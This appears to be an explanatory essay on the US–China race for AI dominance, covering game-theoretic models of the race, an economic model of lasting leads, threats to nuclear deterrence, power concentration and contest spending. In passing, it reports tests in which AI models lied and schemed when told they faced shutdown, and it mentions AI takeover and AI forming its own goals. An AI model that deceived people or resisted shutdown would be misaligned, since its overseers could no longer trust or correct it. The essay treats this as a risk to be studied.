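# How the race for AI dominance creates incentives that resist coordination

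## The argument and the parties to the race

The race for AI dominance is the competition among companies and governments, above all in the United States and China, to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) and put it to use before their rivals do. Many of the people leading the race expect AI to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to do most or all of the mental work that people do, and then superintelligence, which would greatly exceed human ability in nearly every field. Since September 2026 the word "superintelligence" has also had a broader meaning, because the US administration now calls all AI "Super Intelligence". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed on the term at their summit that month. Researchers still use the narrower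 meaning, and the argument about the race depends on it.

That argument starts from the possibility that advanced AI will give its first owner lasting dominance over everyone else. If it does, almost no sum is too large to spend on getting there first. Competitors therefore spend what they can raise, and they use the money and the political influence it brings to clear away whatever slows them down, including bottlenecks such as shortages of electricity or memory chips, as well as permits, regulations and safety tests. When somebody then proposes that everyone slow down, each competitor has to consider that the others might only pretend to. If that dominance really is permanent, a party that keeps the agreement while another cheats loses everything, so it refuses to sign, or signs and keeps a secret programme.

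The strength of this reasoning depends on the winner's advantage, meaning how much more the winner of the race gets than the loser. Two airlines ordering new aircraft are also racing, but the winner's advantage is small because the slower airline will still have passengers the next year.

Sebastian Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, accepts one step of the argument and rejects another in a June 2026 CFR conversation, *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"*. He thinks the AI laboratories are trapped, because progress would continue even if Google closed all its AI work tomorrow. In his view, only the US and Chinese governments, acting together, could slow it down. Yet he rejects the idea that the first laboratory to reach AGI wins, because armies, firms and ministries will take a long time to adopt what it has built, which would make being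 first worth less than the competitors think.

### Aschenbrenner's case for winning

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published a widely read version of the case for racing in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He begins with military power, arguing that superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers working day and night, who could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares the resulting advantage to that of the US-led coalition in the Gulf War, whose weapons were some 20 to 30 years more advanced than Iraq's. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and ample time to dig in, but the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, with 292 coalition dead against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could matter as much, and might even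 let its holder destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them. If AI begins to improve itself very quickly, in what researchers call an intelligence explosion, a lead of a few months might be enough. A lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals is usually called a decisive strategic advantage.

In 2024 Aschenbrenner rated Chinese models as level at best with those of second-tier US laboratories, but he thought Americans were complacent about China. He argued that China could build power stations and data centres faster than the United States, and that it could steal the algorithms, or a finished model, from laboratories with poor security. He also argued that a dictator who held superintelligence could police the population with obedient machines and remove nearly every threat that has ended past dictatorships. He concluded that the United States and its allies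 must win the race.

He also defends winning the race as a safety policy. A country with a two-year lead could stop for six months during an intelligence explosion to make sure it still controls its systems, which a two-month lead would not allow. He calls an international safety treaty "fanciful", arguing that any government worried enough about AI to want one will also see that falling months behind could mean falling behind for good. He would seek a deal later, once the United States is clearly going to win. It would then offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology.

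Much of this is analogy and forecast. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and nobody has shown that AI can find every submarine, though Aschenbrenner allows that unknown frictions could slow progress. The size of the American lead is a more serious problem for the argument. In *Inside China's mind on AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported in September that most experts put Chinese models about half a year behind the best American ones, while granting that there is no solid way to measure the gap. In June, Mallaby put it at eight months. Both figures are closer to the two months that Aschenbrenner fears than to the two years he wants, so the United States is under pressure to hurry but lacks most of the lead time that was supposed to allow for caution. An official in Beijing who applied the same argument to China would also conclude that China should speed up.

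### Harris's criticism, and two kinds of game

In his TED talk *The Narrow Path*, Tristan Harris (2025), a longstanding critic of social media companies, accepts much of the same description. He says that progress in rocketry does little for biotechnology, but progress in general intelligence speeds up every field at once, which is why companies and countries want it so badly. In his account, AI builders give almost no weight to lawsuits, lost jobs and accusations of theft compared with the prize of reaching AGI first, and each reasons that if it holds back, someone else will go ahead.

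Harris disagrees with the racers on two points. He doubts that the winner would control the AI it built, and cites tests in which AI models lied and schemed when told that they faced shutdown. He also thinks that the belief in an inevitable race helps to cause it, because people who call restraint impossible, rather than difficult, stop looking for a way to achieve it. His remedy is common knowledge. If everyone knows that everyone else finds the present course unacceptable, he argues, the rational choice is to coordinate. He points to the nuclear test ban treaty and to the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, but concedes that AI is much harder. A country that secretly kept making ozone-destroying chemicals could expect to gain some money, but not to dominate the world, as the winner of the AI race might hope to.

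In game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, an equilibrium is a situation in which no party can do better by changing its own behaviour alone. A race that every party joins can be an equilibrium even when all of them dislike it.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off with joint restraint. Trust does not solve the problem, because even a company certain that its rival would stop would gain by continuing. An agreement therefore needs penalties, or some other change that makes cheating less rewarding. In a coordination game, each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained, and racing if the other races. Both outcomes are equilibria, and the parties lack assurance that the other will hold back. Verification (checking that the other party is keeping an agreement) may be enough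 to provide it. Harris's hope for common knowledge makes most sense in a coordination game. Aschenbrenner's pessimism fits the prisoner's dilemma better, although he also gives weight to the fear of what others will do.

A footnote in *Situational Awareness* argues that the stability of an arms control agreement depends on how much a side could gain by cheating. The agreements of the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of nuclear weapons each. Either could have started a crash programme to build more without overpowering the other, so cheating would have gained little and the arrangement was stable. If both sides had disarmed completely, a small secret programme could have upset the balance. Aschenbrenner thinks an agreement on AI would be unstable in the same way, because a few months' lead might be decisive. Someone who thinks that cheating would gain less,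 or that others would notice it sooner, can accept his reasoning and still expect a treaty to hold. The parties' beliefs about control also matter, because a side that expects AI to escape its builder's control has less reason to build it.

### Who competes, and for what

The front-runners are American and include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, now write most of the code at the leading laboratories and do a growing share of their research. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants AI to build its own successor without human help by 2028. The systems are already dangerous in some hands. Mallaby describes how US officials restricted Anthropic's Mythos model in spring 2026 after realising that its skill at cyberattacks could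 threaten the financial system.

These companies compete for customers, and they can win back the ones they lose. Aschenbrenner gives the example of Google, which looked far behind when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 but was competing hard again a year and a half later. Some of the companies also believe that nobody will ever catch the first laboratory to reach AGI, a view Mallaby found to be particularly strong at Anthropic. Yet Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 to "pace the frontier", which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Altman and Musk agreed, which Catherine Thorbecke described as rare in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), though she called the phrase "incredibly hollow". The proposal fits the race argument, which predicts that a company may want to slow down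 but will not do so alone. However, a leader that wanted to preserve its lead would make much the same proposal, and ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reports that many in China interpreted it that way.

Investors supply the money and want a return on it. Their broader aims are harder to document. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) told clients that AI was becoming "the whole ballgame" in geopolitics, with both economic opportunities and strategic risks. Advice to clients is weak evidence of what motivates investors, but it shows that they are hearing AI described in terms of national rivalry.

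In *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025, the White House declared a race for "global dominance" in AI and promised to win it. In the introduction, excerpted in CNAS's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), it predicts that the country with the biggest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain "broad economic and military benefits". On the government's *AI Action Plan* web page, "military" has become "security". Much of the plan concerns standards, exports and alliances, so the prize includes political influence over other countries as well as military strength.

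The measures broadly match the argument. Officials promised to speed up permits, expand the electricity grid, remove "red tape" and steer federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI rules. But parts of the full text, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), fit less well with a pure sprint. The plan says that the inner workings of the most advanced systems are poorly understood, and it recommends research into controlling them. It also identifies slow adoption, rather than a lack of better models, as the bottleneck to AI's full potential.

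China's government wants AI spread through the whole economy and under the Communist Party's control. VandeHei cites a goal of integrating AI across 90% of the economy by 2030 and sees no American equivalent. Military strength and the Party's own safety are also part of the programme. Janes, the defence publisher, reads the 15th Five-Year Plan, China's blueprint for 2026 to 2030, as prioritising "intelligentised" warfare. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that AI could serve "cognitive warfare against China" and threaten its political system.

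Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have so far competed largely on price and reach. They release models that anyone may download. VandeHei counted five Chinese models among the six most popular on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services.

Several firms can share a market and the benefits of wide adoption. Military security is harder to share, because a gain for one side may leave the other exposed even if both grow richer. The US and Chinese governments' public positions have wavered accordingly. In mid-September both refused a slowdown. Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president, and a Chinese spokesman spoke of "fear-mongering". Later that month they agreed on a channel for talks about AI safety. In November, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) records, they took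 opposite positions in public, and a day later Trump announced that they had agreed on "joint guardrails".

### Is China racing towards superintelligence?

Aschenbrenner predicted a full-scale Chinese effort once the country's leaders took AGI seriously. The best official evidence that they now do is one phrase in the Five-Year Plan adopted in March 2026, a commitment to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. The planners also promised "extraordinary measures" to reduce dependence on foreign technology, including chips.

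The phrase may mean less than it seems to. In a LessWrong forum discussion, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*, one participant pointed out that the Chinese words have appeared in AI plans since 2017 and arguably mean "general-purpose" AI, without implying that it would surpass people. Someone replied that a five-year plan carries more weight than those earlier documents because officials' promotions usually depend on its priorities. Trivium China itself reads "explore" as a sign of caution, and AI Safety China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* finds the reference notable but brief in a plan still mostly about near-term uses. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* likewise finds that Beijing puts broad deployment ahead of a sole focus on the frontier.

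Kyle Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers. Chinese companies are more mixed. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes most Chinese developers as less interested in AGI as a turning point in history, except for DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu.

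By November 2026 there were more exceptions. The blogger jacquesthibs reported in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) that the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist regards self-improving AI as "a very plain idea". That month the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a warning that AI in an intelligence explosion could form its own goals and threaten human survival, but the warning did not include a call to slow down. To jacquesthibs, Chinese companies seem to have begun to take AGI seriously, but not yet superintelligence.

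China is competing hard for AI power, and some of its companies now aim to build self-improving systems, but there is little sign of a state project to reach superintelligence first. This is a narrower claim than the one usually heard in Washington. It is harder to tell whether the apparent lack of such a project reflects choice or necessity. A country short of good chips would probably emphasise cheap models and wide adoption anyway, and more chips might change its aims.

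American behaviour may not depend on whether China is actually racing. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) argued that it was US companies that were racing to AGI, and observed that commissions and prominent think tanks were nevertheless urging the government to set up an AGI "Manhattan Project", named after the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. An official who believes a rival is racing has the same reason to hurry even if that belief is wrong, and a visible American race to AGI gives Chinese leaders a reason to start racing too.

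## How a lead in AI could become lasting dominance

A lead of a few months becomes dominance only if something widens it faster than rivals can close it, or if the leader uses the time to do something rivals cannot undo. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which examines how a state with powerful AI might reassure others, defines a decisive strategic advantage as a position that lets its holder secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power and that the holder can keep indefinitely. The race argument depends largely on that permanence, because a government that expected its rival's supremacy to last ten years might decide to wait it out, even if it hated the prospect.

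A lead in AI could become lasting dominance through the economy, military power or a country's own politics. A formal model now describes the economic route. Strategists still disagree about the military one, and the argument for the political one rests mostly on reasoning about what rulers need from the people they rule.

### The economic route

Technological leads usually fade after some years, as rivals copy the product and invest in the same machines. In the RAND Corporation report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) asks when AI would break this pattern. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that widens through feedback within the economy until no policy available to the follower could restore the balance in time to matter.

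The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks three gaps between them:

- The technology gap, Δx, is the difference in how productive each side's technology makes a unit of work, whether a person or an AI does it.
- The deployment gap, Δz, is the difference in how widely each side uses AI across its economy.
- The hardware gap, Δh, is the difference in the chips, data centres and power that each side has for running AI.

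All three are logarithms of ratios, so 0 means parity, 0.7 means that the leader is ahead by about two to one, and 4.6 means a hundred to one. Their yearly rates of change are:

dΔx/dt = φ + λx·Δx + β·min(Δz, Δh)

dΔz/dt = ξ + ρ·Δx + λz·Δz − τ·max(Δz − Δh, 0)

dΔh/dt = ψ + μ·Δy + λh·Δh

The terms φ, ξ and ψ are the leader's head start, which fades after a set number of months. Each λ describes how a gap affects its own growth. A negative λ represents imitation and other effects that help a follower catch up. For example, at λx = −0.14, half the technology gap would disappear in about five years. A positive λx represents an intelligence explosion, because a larger technology gap then grows faster.

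The other terms connect the gaps. β is learning by doing, since AI in wide use generates data and experience that help improve it. ρ is the effect of quality on adoption, since better systems are worth using in more places. τ lowers deployment when it outruns the available hardware. μ measures how strongly an income lead, Δy, increases the building of hardware.

When hardware is plentiful and the head start is over, technology and deployment form a loop of their own. Leads then shrink only if both of these conditions hold:

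λx + λz < 0

λx·λz > βρ

The sum rules out cases in which a gap reinforces itself too strongly for catching up elsewhere to compensate. The product concerns the loop between technology and deployment. A technology gap of 1 can sustain a deployment gap of ρ/|λz|, which can in turn sustain a technology gap of βρ/(λx·λz). The lead shrinks with each trip round the loop if that last figure is below 1, and grows if it is above 1.

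Sytsma illustrates this with values for different hypotheses about AI. In the "scaling wall" case, λx and λz are both −0.25, so their product is 0.0625, while β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1, so their product is only 0.005. The sum of the two λs is also negative, so the lead fades. In the "development flywheel" case, λx and λz are both −0.2, so followers catch up almost as readily as before, and the product is 0.04. But β and ρ are both 0.9, and their product of 0.81 is about twenty times that limit. Even without self-improving AI, the logarithmic gap would double roughly once a year as long as hardware stayed plentiful, so a lead of two to one would grow to four to one after about a year and sixteen to one after about two.

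### Why a hardware shortage can protect the leader

In Sytsma's model, a shortage of chips or electricity slows the leader by stopping it from using its AI everywhere at once, but it also means the follower has to match the leader's data centres as well as its AI. A follower that obtains a good AI system can use it straight away when hardware is plentiful, but when hardware is short, the system is of little use without data centres to run it, and the richer side can build more of those. Sytsma calls this advantage a moat. The extra capacity lets the leader use AI more widely, which improves the AI and raises the leader's income, and that income pays for more data centres.

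If investment responds quickly to productivity and λx is negative, a lead protected in this way widens when βμ > λx(λh + μ). In the flywheel case, μ is 0.1 and λh is −0.2, so the left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.02. The lead therefore still grows, but the logarithmic gap takes about four and a half years to double, compared with one year when hardware is ample.

### What the simulations can and cannot tell us

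Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges in 4,000 runs, each covering 20 years. The head start lasted from three months to two years, and investment responded to productivity either quickly or slowly. The table shows the share of runs in which the leader reached 100 times the follower's income. If the two started with equal incomes, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower for two decades to get that far ahead.

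| Head start | Fast investment | Slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

Conditions were stable and leads faded in about a fifth of runs, and a longer head start hardly changed that share. In the remaining runs, conditions were unstable but the gap did not reach a hundredfold. The leader in those runs was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years, which few people would call dominance.

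These percentages depend heavily on the ranges from which the parameters were drawn. λx was drawn uniformly from between −0.30 and 0.50, so about five in eight runs were based on the assumption that AI progress feeds on itself in the leader's favour. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a positive λx. This means roughly three-quarters of the runs with a positive λx reached that gap, compared with about one in twenty of the others.

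The upper limit of 0.50 also rests on several estimates. Sytsma starts from an estimate that software progress is equivalent to doubling AI's computing power every six months, supposes that automated research would make this four times faster, counts half of the gain as relevant, and assumes the leader keeps a quarter of that after rivals have copied what they can. No measurement supports the quarter. The calculation also gives a constant rate at which the leader pulls away, whereas in the model the term λx makes the leader pull away faster the further ahead it is. A reader who doubts that AI progress will favour the leader in this way can take the model as support for the sceptics.

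Sytsma also tested policies that a follower could adopt once the leader was already five times richer. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced computing and slows its construction of new capacity. "Ecosystem containment" keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets through standards, procurement rules and limits on access to platforms. The next table gives the share of hundredfold gaps that each policy prevented within the 20 years.

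| Policy and strength | With self-reinforcing AI progress | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial, weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Full-stack denial, medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial, strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment, weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Ecosystem containment, medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Ecosystem containment, strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When AI progress reinforced itself, even strong denial usually failed, and when it failed it delayed the gap by little more than a year. Starting well before the lead reached fivefold raised the success rate to about one in four. Without self-reinforcing progress, denial nearly always worked, though that result rests on only about 80 runs. It is also hard to see how a country with a fifth of the leader's income could impose such controls unless it held a part of the supply chain that the leader could not replace. The best-known chip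 controls in force today are those that the United States, the leader, imposes on China.

Three assumptions limit the conclusions of Sytsma's model. The first is that AI can replace human labour completely, although Sytsma argues in an appendix that relaxing this need not prevent a decisive advantage. The second is that AI stays under its operators' control. A leader that lost control of its systems could not count on the income that drives the loop. The third is that imitation has a fixed strength. If followers imitated the leader more strongly as they fell further behind, the lead would eventually settle at a very large but finite size.

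Wealth also does not automatically bring obedience, a question Sytsma leaves open. In a March 2026 interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out that the United States and South Korea together have a 1,000-fold economic advantage over North Korea. That is ten times the gap that counts as extreme in the RAND simulations, yet the two allies have little ability to make North Korea, which has nuclear weapons, do anything it strongly opposes.

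### Could AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

The leader could also turn better AI into military dominance by using it to improve intelligence, design weapons faster and build them more cheaply. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) distinguishes two possible results. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries in many ways, but nuclear deterrence would still hold. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would have overturned the nuclear balance as well and could do what it liked with its rivals. A strategic monopoly could make a lead permanent, because a state able to disarm its rivals could also forbid them to build competing AI.

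Deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who joined Winter-Levy in the 80,000 Hours interview, described three ways to take that ability away. An attacker could destroy all of a rival's weapons at once, disable the networks that carry the order to launch, or build defences good enough to stop the missiles that survive.

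*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that cost, more than physics, has kept effective missile defence out of reach. The paper compares what one side spends to add a weapon with what the other must spend to counter it, known as the cost-exchange ratio. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker. AI could reduce the cost of military hardware by taking over much of the design, analysis and compliance work that makes it expensive, but only the country that had the AI would benefit.

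Pimpale thinks that costs could fall about tenfold by the mid-2030s, so the leader could afford several enormous projects at once. Radar satellites would look for the wakes of submarines and follow mobile missile launchers, and satellites with lasers would search the top 200 metres of the sea. Underwater drones would track whatever the satellites found, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would be ready to shoot down any missiles that escaped. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads. Pimpale thinks this might reduce the deaths from a first strike from millions to tens of thousands and so weaken the taboo against launching one. In this account, the leader's advantage grows because each saving lets it build more, while the follower still pays the old price for every countermeasure.

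Pimpale's figures leave less margin than the argument suggests. In the paper's example, a tenfold saving would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile. Making defence much cheaper than attack, with a $100,000 interceptor, would require a hundredfold saving. Pimpale cites the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where research, development and overheads make up between about half and two-thirds of spending. Eliminating all of that would still leave costs at a third to a half of their present level. The rest of the saving would have to come from production and components, where some savings are possible. For example, a star tracker, which measures which way a satellite is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its parts may be worth only a few thousand.

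Lalwani and Winter-Levy think nuclear deterrence will probably survive. Submarines are the hardest target for an attacker, because radar hardly works in seawater and the search area covers tens of millions of square miles. AI could help find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites, but the defender could jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Missing even one submarine could leave the defender with a large arsenal, since a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines for parts of the Cold War, but never good enough for a disarming strike.

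AI has better prospects against missile launchers on land, where it could examine far more satellite images than human analysts have time for. But the countermeasures are cheap. A country can stretch nets over its roads, build decoys or drive its launchers faster. Winter-Levy mentions a possible American missile defence system, costing $3.5 trillion over 20 years, that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Cutting the lines of command might not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister for use if an attack has destroyed the country, and the Soviet Union built a system to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most uncertain threat to command networks, but an attacker could not test its methods on the real networks without appearing to start a war.

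Other specialists disagree about whether AI would help attackers or defenders more. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites James Fearon's view that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome a defender's countermeasures. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes Edward Geist's argument that AI could be a "fog of war machine", better at deceiving an attacker than at revealing the battlefield. *Superintelligence Strategy* uses the same phrase to warn that leaders who cannot tell what a rival is doing may misjudge its intentions.

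Strategists also disagree about how complete a first strike would have to be. Many academic theorists hold that if a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons got through, the attacker would have gained nothing worthwhile. US policy has long aimed to limit the damage an enemy could do, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. If that view is right, an AI lead could make American threats more credible well before it made a disarming strike safe.

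Rapid AI progress could upset the defender's advantage. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), constant innovation could probably preserve the ability to retaliate, but nuclear forces change slowly. The United States formally began building the first of its new Columbia-class submarines in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031. Even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. If an intelligence explosion delivered decades of military research in a year or two, a rival could be unable to redesign its forces in time, even if it saw the threat clearly. It might also miss the threat entirely, since Winter-Levy notes that a leap in the analysis of intelligence already collected would be nearly invisible from outside, whereas a vast new network of sensors would give some warning.

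If AI progresses gradually, the stronger argument is that deterrence will survive, because an attacker must solve every problem at once, while only one part of the defender's force has to escape for deterrence to hold. That argument is much weaker if AI leaps ahead suddenly, as Lalwani and Winter-Levy acknowledge. A commentary from LawAI argues that if AGI leaves deterrence intact, the winner of the race will not rule the world, and if AGI threatens deterrence, it endangers international security whoever wins.

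Rivals would act before a lead became lasting dominance. *Demonstrating Restraint* warns that they might accept a risk of nuclear war to prevent a threat to their sovereignty. Pimpale lists sabotaging training runs and attacking data centres among the follower's options, but thinks they would work only if used early. A country would therefore be in most danger just before it gained a strategic monopoly.

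### How AI could entrench a government or a small group

Rulers need soldiers who will fire, officials who will carry out orders and workers whose output they can tax, and any of these people can refuse. The attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991 failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. A government that could give such jobs to machines would no longer have to worry about people refusing.

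Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists "human takeover" by whoever controls superintelligence as a danger separate from a takeover by AI itself. Those in control might be a government, a faction within it or the managers of a company. They would start out controlling the most capable AI systems and deciding which orders those systems refuse. Each time they replaced people with AI, the next replacement would become easier. AI that monitors communications could identify the officials most likely to object, and AI that does their work would make it possible to dismiss them. Once machines produced most of a country's income, a general strike would do the rulers little harm. According to Sytsma, if AI fully replaced labour, everyone else would have economic value only through what they owned. A ruler who controlled the property laws could confiscate those assets.

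The pace of change would make such dominance harder to resist. Forethought expects AI to drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade, while many political institutions keep to rigid schedules. At ten times the usual pace, a four-year term of office would contain 40 years of technical change. The group in power at the start of the term could stop needing its soldiers and officials before the next election.

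A group trying to use AI to take and keep power would face several obstacles. Replacing an army takes robots as well as software, and somebody has to build them. Until machines can run the power stations and data centres, the people who do will have leverage over the rulers. Members of the ruling group may also fall out over who gives the machines their orders. To make a takeover less likely, Forethought proposes spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping the most advanced AI available to many parties. The race discourages these measures, because a government that fears losing will want to concentrate its computing power and keep its best models secret.

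No government has yet replaced its army or civil service with AI, so this route is inferred from how regimes have kept or lost power. Replacing them would�protect a regime only from its own population. The regime might still lose ground to other countries, and to dominate them it would also need an economic or military advantage.

### How long would a lead last?

The best-known precedent is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons, which began in 1945 and ended with the first Soviet test in 1949. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts that the United States then tried to lock in its remaining advantage by greatly enlarging its stockpile, but much of the gap had disappeared by the early 1960s. The United States also did not use its monopoly to disarm the Soviet Union. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that US leaders doubted the public would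 tolerate an unprovoked nuclear attack and did not want to start another war. Technological superiority did not bring the United States victory in Vietnam or against the Taliban.

Unlike AI, atomic bombs did little to help their owners design better ones, so the American nuclear lead had no equivalent of a positive λx. The monopoly is therefore better evidence of how leaders behave when they are briefly ahead than of how long an AI lead would last.

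Leads in AI have so far been much shorter than four years. In June 2026, Mallaby estimated that China was eight months behind, and that September VandeHei reported a gap of half a year. Leading Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone may download, so these figures also roughly indicate how far such models trail closed American ones. Comparisons of public models exclude unreleased ones, so the actual lead may be longer.

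A lead of a few months can still matter a great deal if progress is fast enough. Forethought calculated in 2025 that if trends continued until AI research effort matched human effort, the AI effort would keep growing at least 25-fold a year. At that rate, a follower six months behind would have a fifth of the leader's AI research effort, and one eight months behind would have less than an eighth. If growth accelerated, the ratio between leader and follower would grow even if the delay stayed the same. The delay does not seem to be growing, although two estimates made three months apart are weak evidence.

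Theft could shorten a lead further. Rendall and colleagues mention the view that espionage might make any advantage short-lived, and a thief who obtained a finished model would avoid the whole cost of training it. But the thief would still need chips to run it, so a country short of them could steal the best model in the world and run far fewer copies than its owner. In that situation, Sytsma's moat protects the leader.

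Slow adoption works against the leader at first. To estimate how quickly deployment gaps close, Sytsma used smartphones, which took four years to go from 10% to 50% adoption. If firms and ministries take that long to absorb a new AI system, a six-month lead will produce little extra income before the follower has something equivalent. Mallaby objects on these grounds to the idea that the first laboratory to reach AGI wins. But slow institutions also delay the follower's defences, above all its nuclear forces. A short lead is most dangerous where the leader can exploit it through software alone, by breaking into a rival's networks or using its AI to develop the next generation of AI, because neither depends on factories or the public catching up.

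## How the size of the prize drives spending

A company that thinks a lead in AI might last has to decide how much to pay for a chance at it. Economists study such decisions as contests, in which several parties spend money on something only one of them will get, and the losers do not recover what they spent. Corchón's *The theory of contests* contrasts contests with ordinary markets, where people trade things they already own. The standard model comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, who wanted to understand how much firms would spend on lobbying for government favours.

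### Tullock's contest

In Tullock's model, a competitor's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. Let V be the winner's advantage, x what one company spends and X what its rivals spend between them. Compared with losing without spending anything, the company can expect to gain

V·x/(x + X) − x

It keeps spending until one more dollar adds only a dollar to the first term, which happens when V·X/(x + X)² = 1. With n equal competitors, X is (n − 1)x, so each of them spends

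x = V(n − 1)/n²

and together they spend V(n − 1)/n.

If winning is worth $1 trillion more than losing, two competitors would spend $250 billion each, or half the prize in total. Five would spend less each, $160 billion, but $800 billion in total. Each competitor's expected gain after spending would fall from $250 billion with two competitors to $40 billion with five.

Much of this spending only offsets what rivals spend. If all five companies halved their budgets to $80 billion, each would still have a one-in-five chance of winning, and together they would save $400 billion. But a company that cut its budget alone would be worse off. The table shows one competitor's expected gain in a two-company race for a $1 trillion prize, where each company can spend either $100 billion or $250 billion.

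| | Rival spends $100 billion | Rival spends $250 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Company spends $100 billion | $400 billion | $186 billion |
| Company spends $250 billion | $464 billion | $250 billion |

The contest is a prisoner's dilemma because the company does better with the larger budget whatever its rival does, even though both would gain $150 billion by agreeing on the smaller one.

A potential loss raises V as much as an equal potential gain. A start-up that would gain $1 trillion by winning and nothing by losing has a V of $1 trillion. So does an established company that would gain $600 billion by winning and lose $400 billion of its present business if a rival won. Two such established companies would again spend $250 billion each, and on average each would end up $150 billion poorer. They would spend it anyway, because a company that stayed out would lose $400 billion.

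*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds something similar in a model where AGI could also cause a catastrophe for everyone. In the model's "suicide region", competition makes firms invest and deploy as fast as possible even though they expect a loss. One proposed remedy is to share the prize. In Tullock's model, if the winner had to give the loser a quarter of a $1 trillion prize, V would fall to $500 billion and both companies would halve their spending.

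The results change with the rules of the contest. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) analyzes a general version in which the odds of winning depend on spending raised to a power τ. In Tullock's simplest case, τ = 1. If τ is 2, a company that spends twice as much as its rival is four times as likely to win, and two competitors together spend the entire $1 trillion. In the simplest model, competitors also spend the same fraction of any prize. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) shows that this fraction can grow with the prize when each further unit of effort costs more than the last.

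Contests with several rounds are less wasteful. According to *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026), competitors in them never spend the full value of the prize, partly because those who fall behind become discouraged. Google, however, was not discouraged when it fell behind in AI, and has spent more and more since.

### What the companies spend

The biggest spenders are Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), their capital spending, mainly on data centres and the equipment inside them, came to more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That was 84% more than a year earlier. The companies also raised their full-year spending plans during the year.

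| Company | 2026 plan in January | 2026 plan in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | at least $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | at least $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

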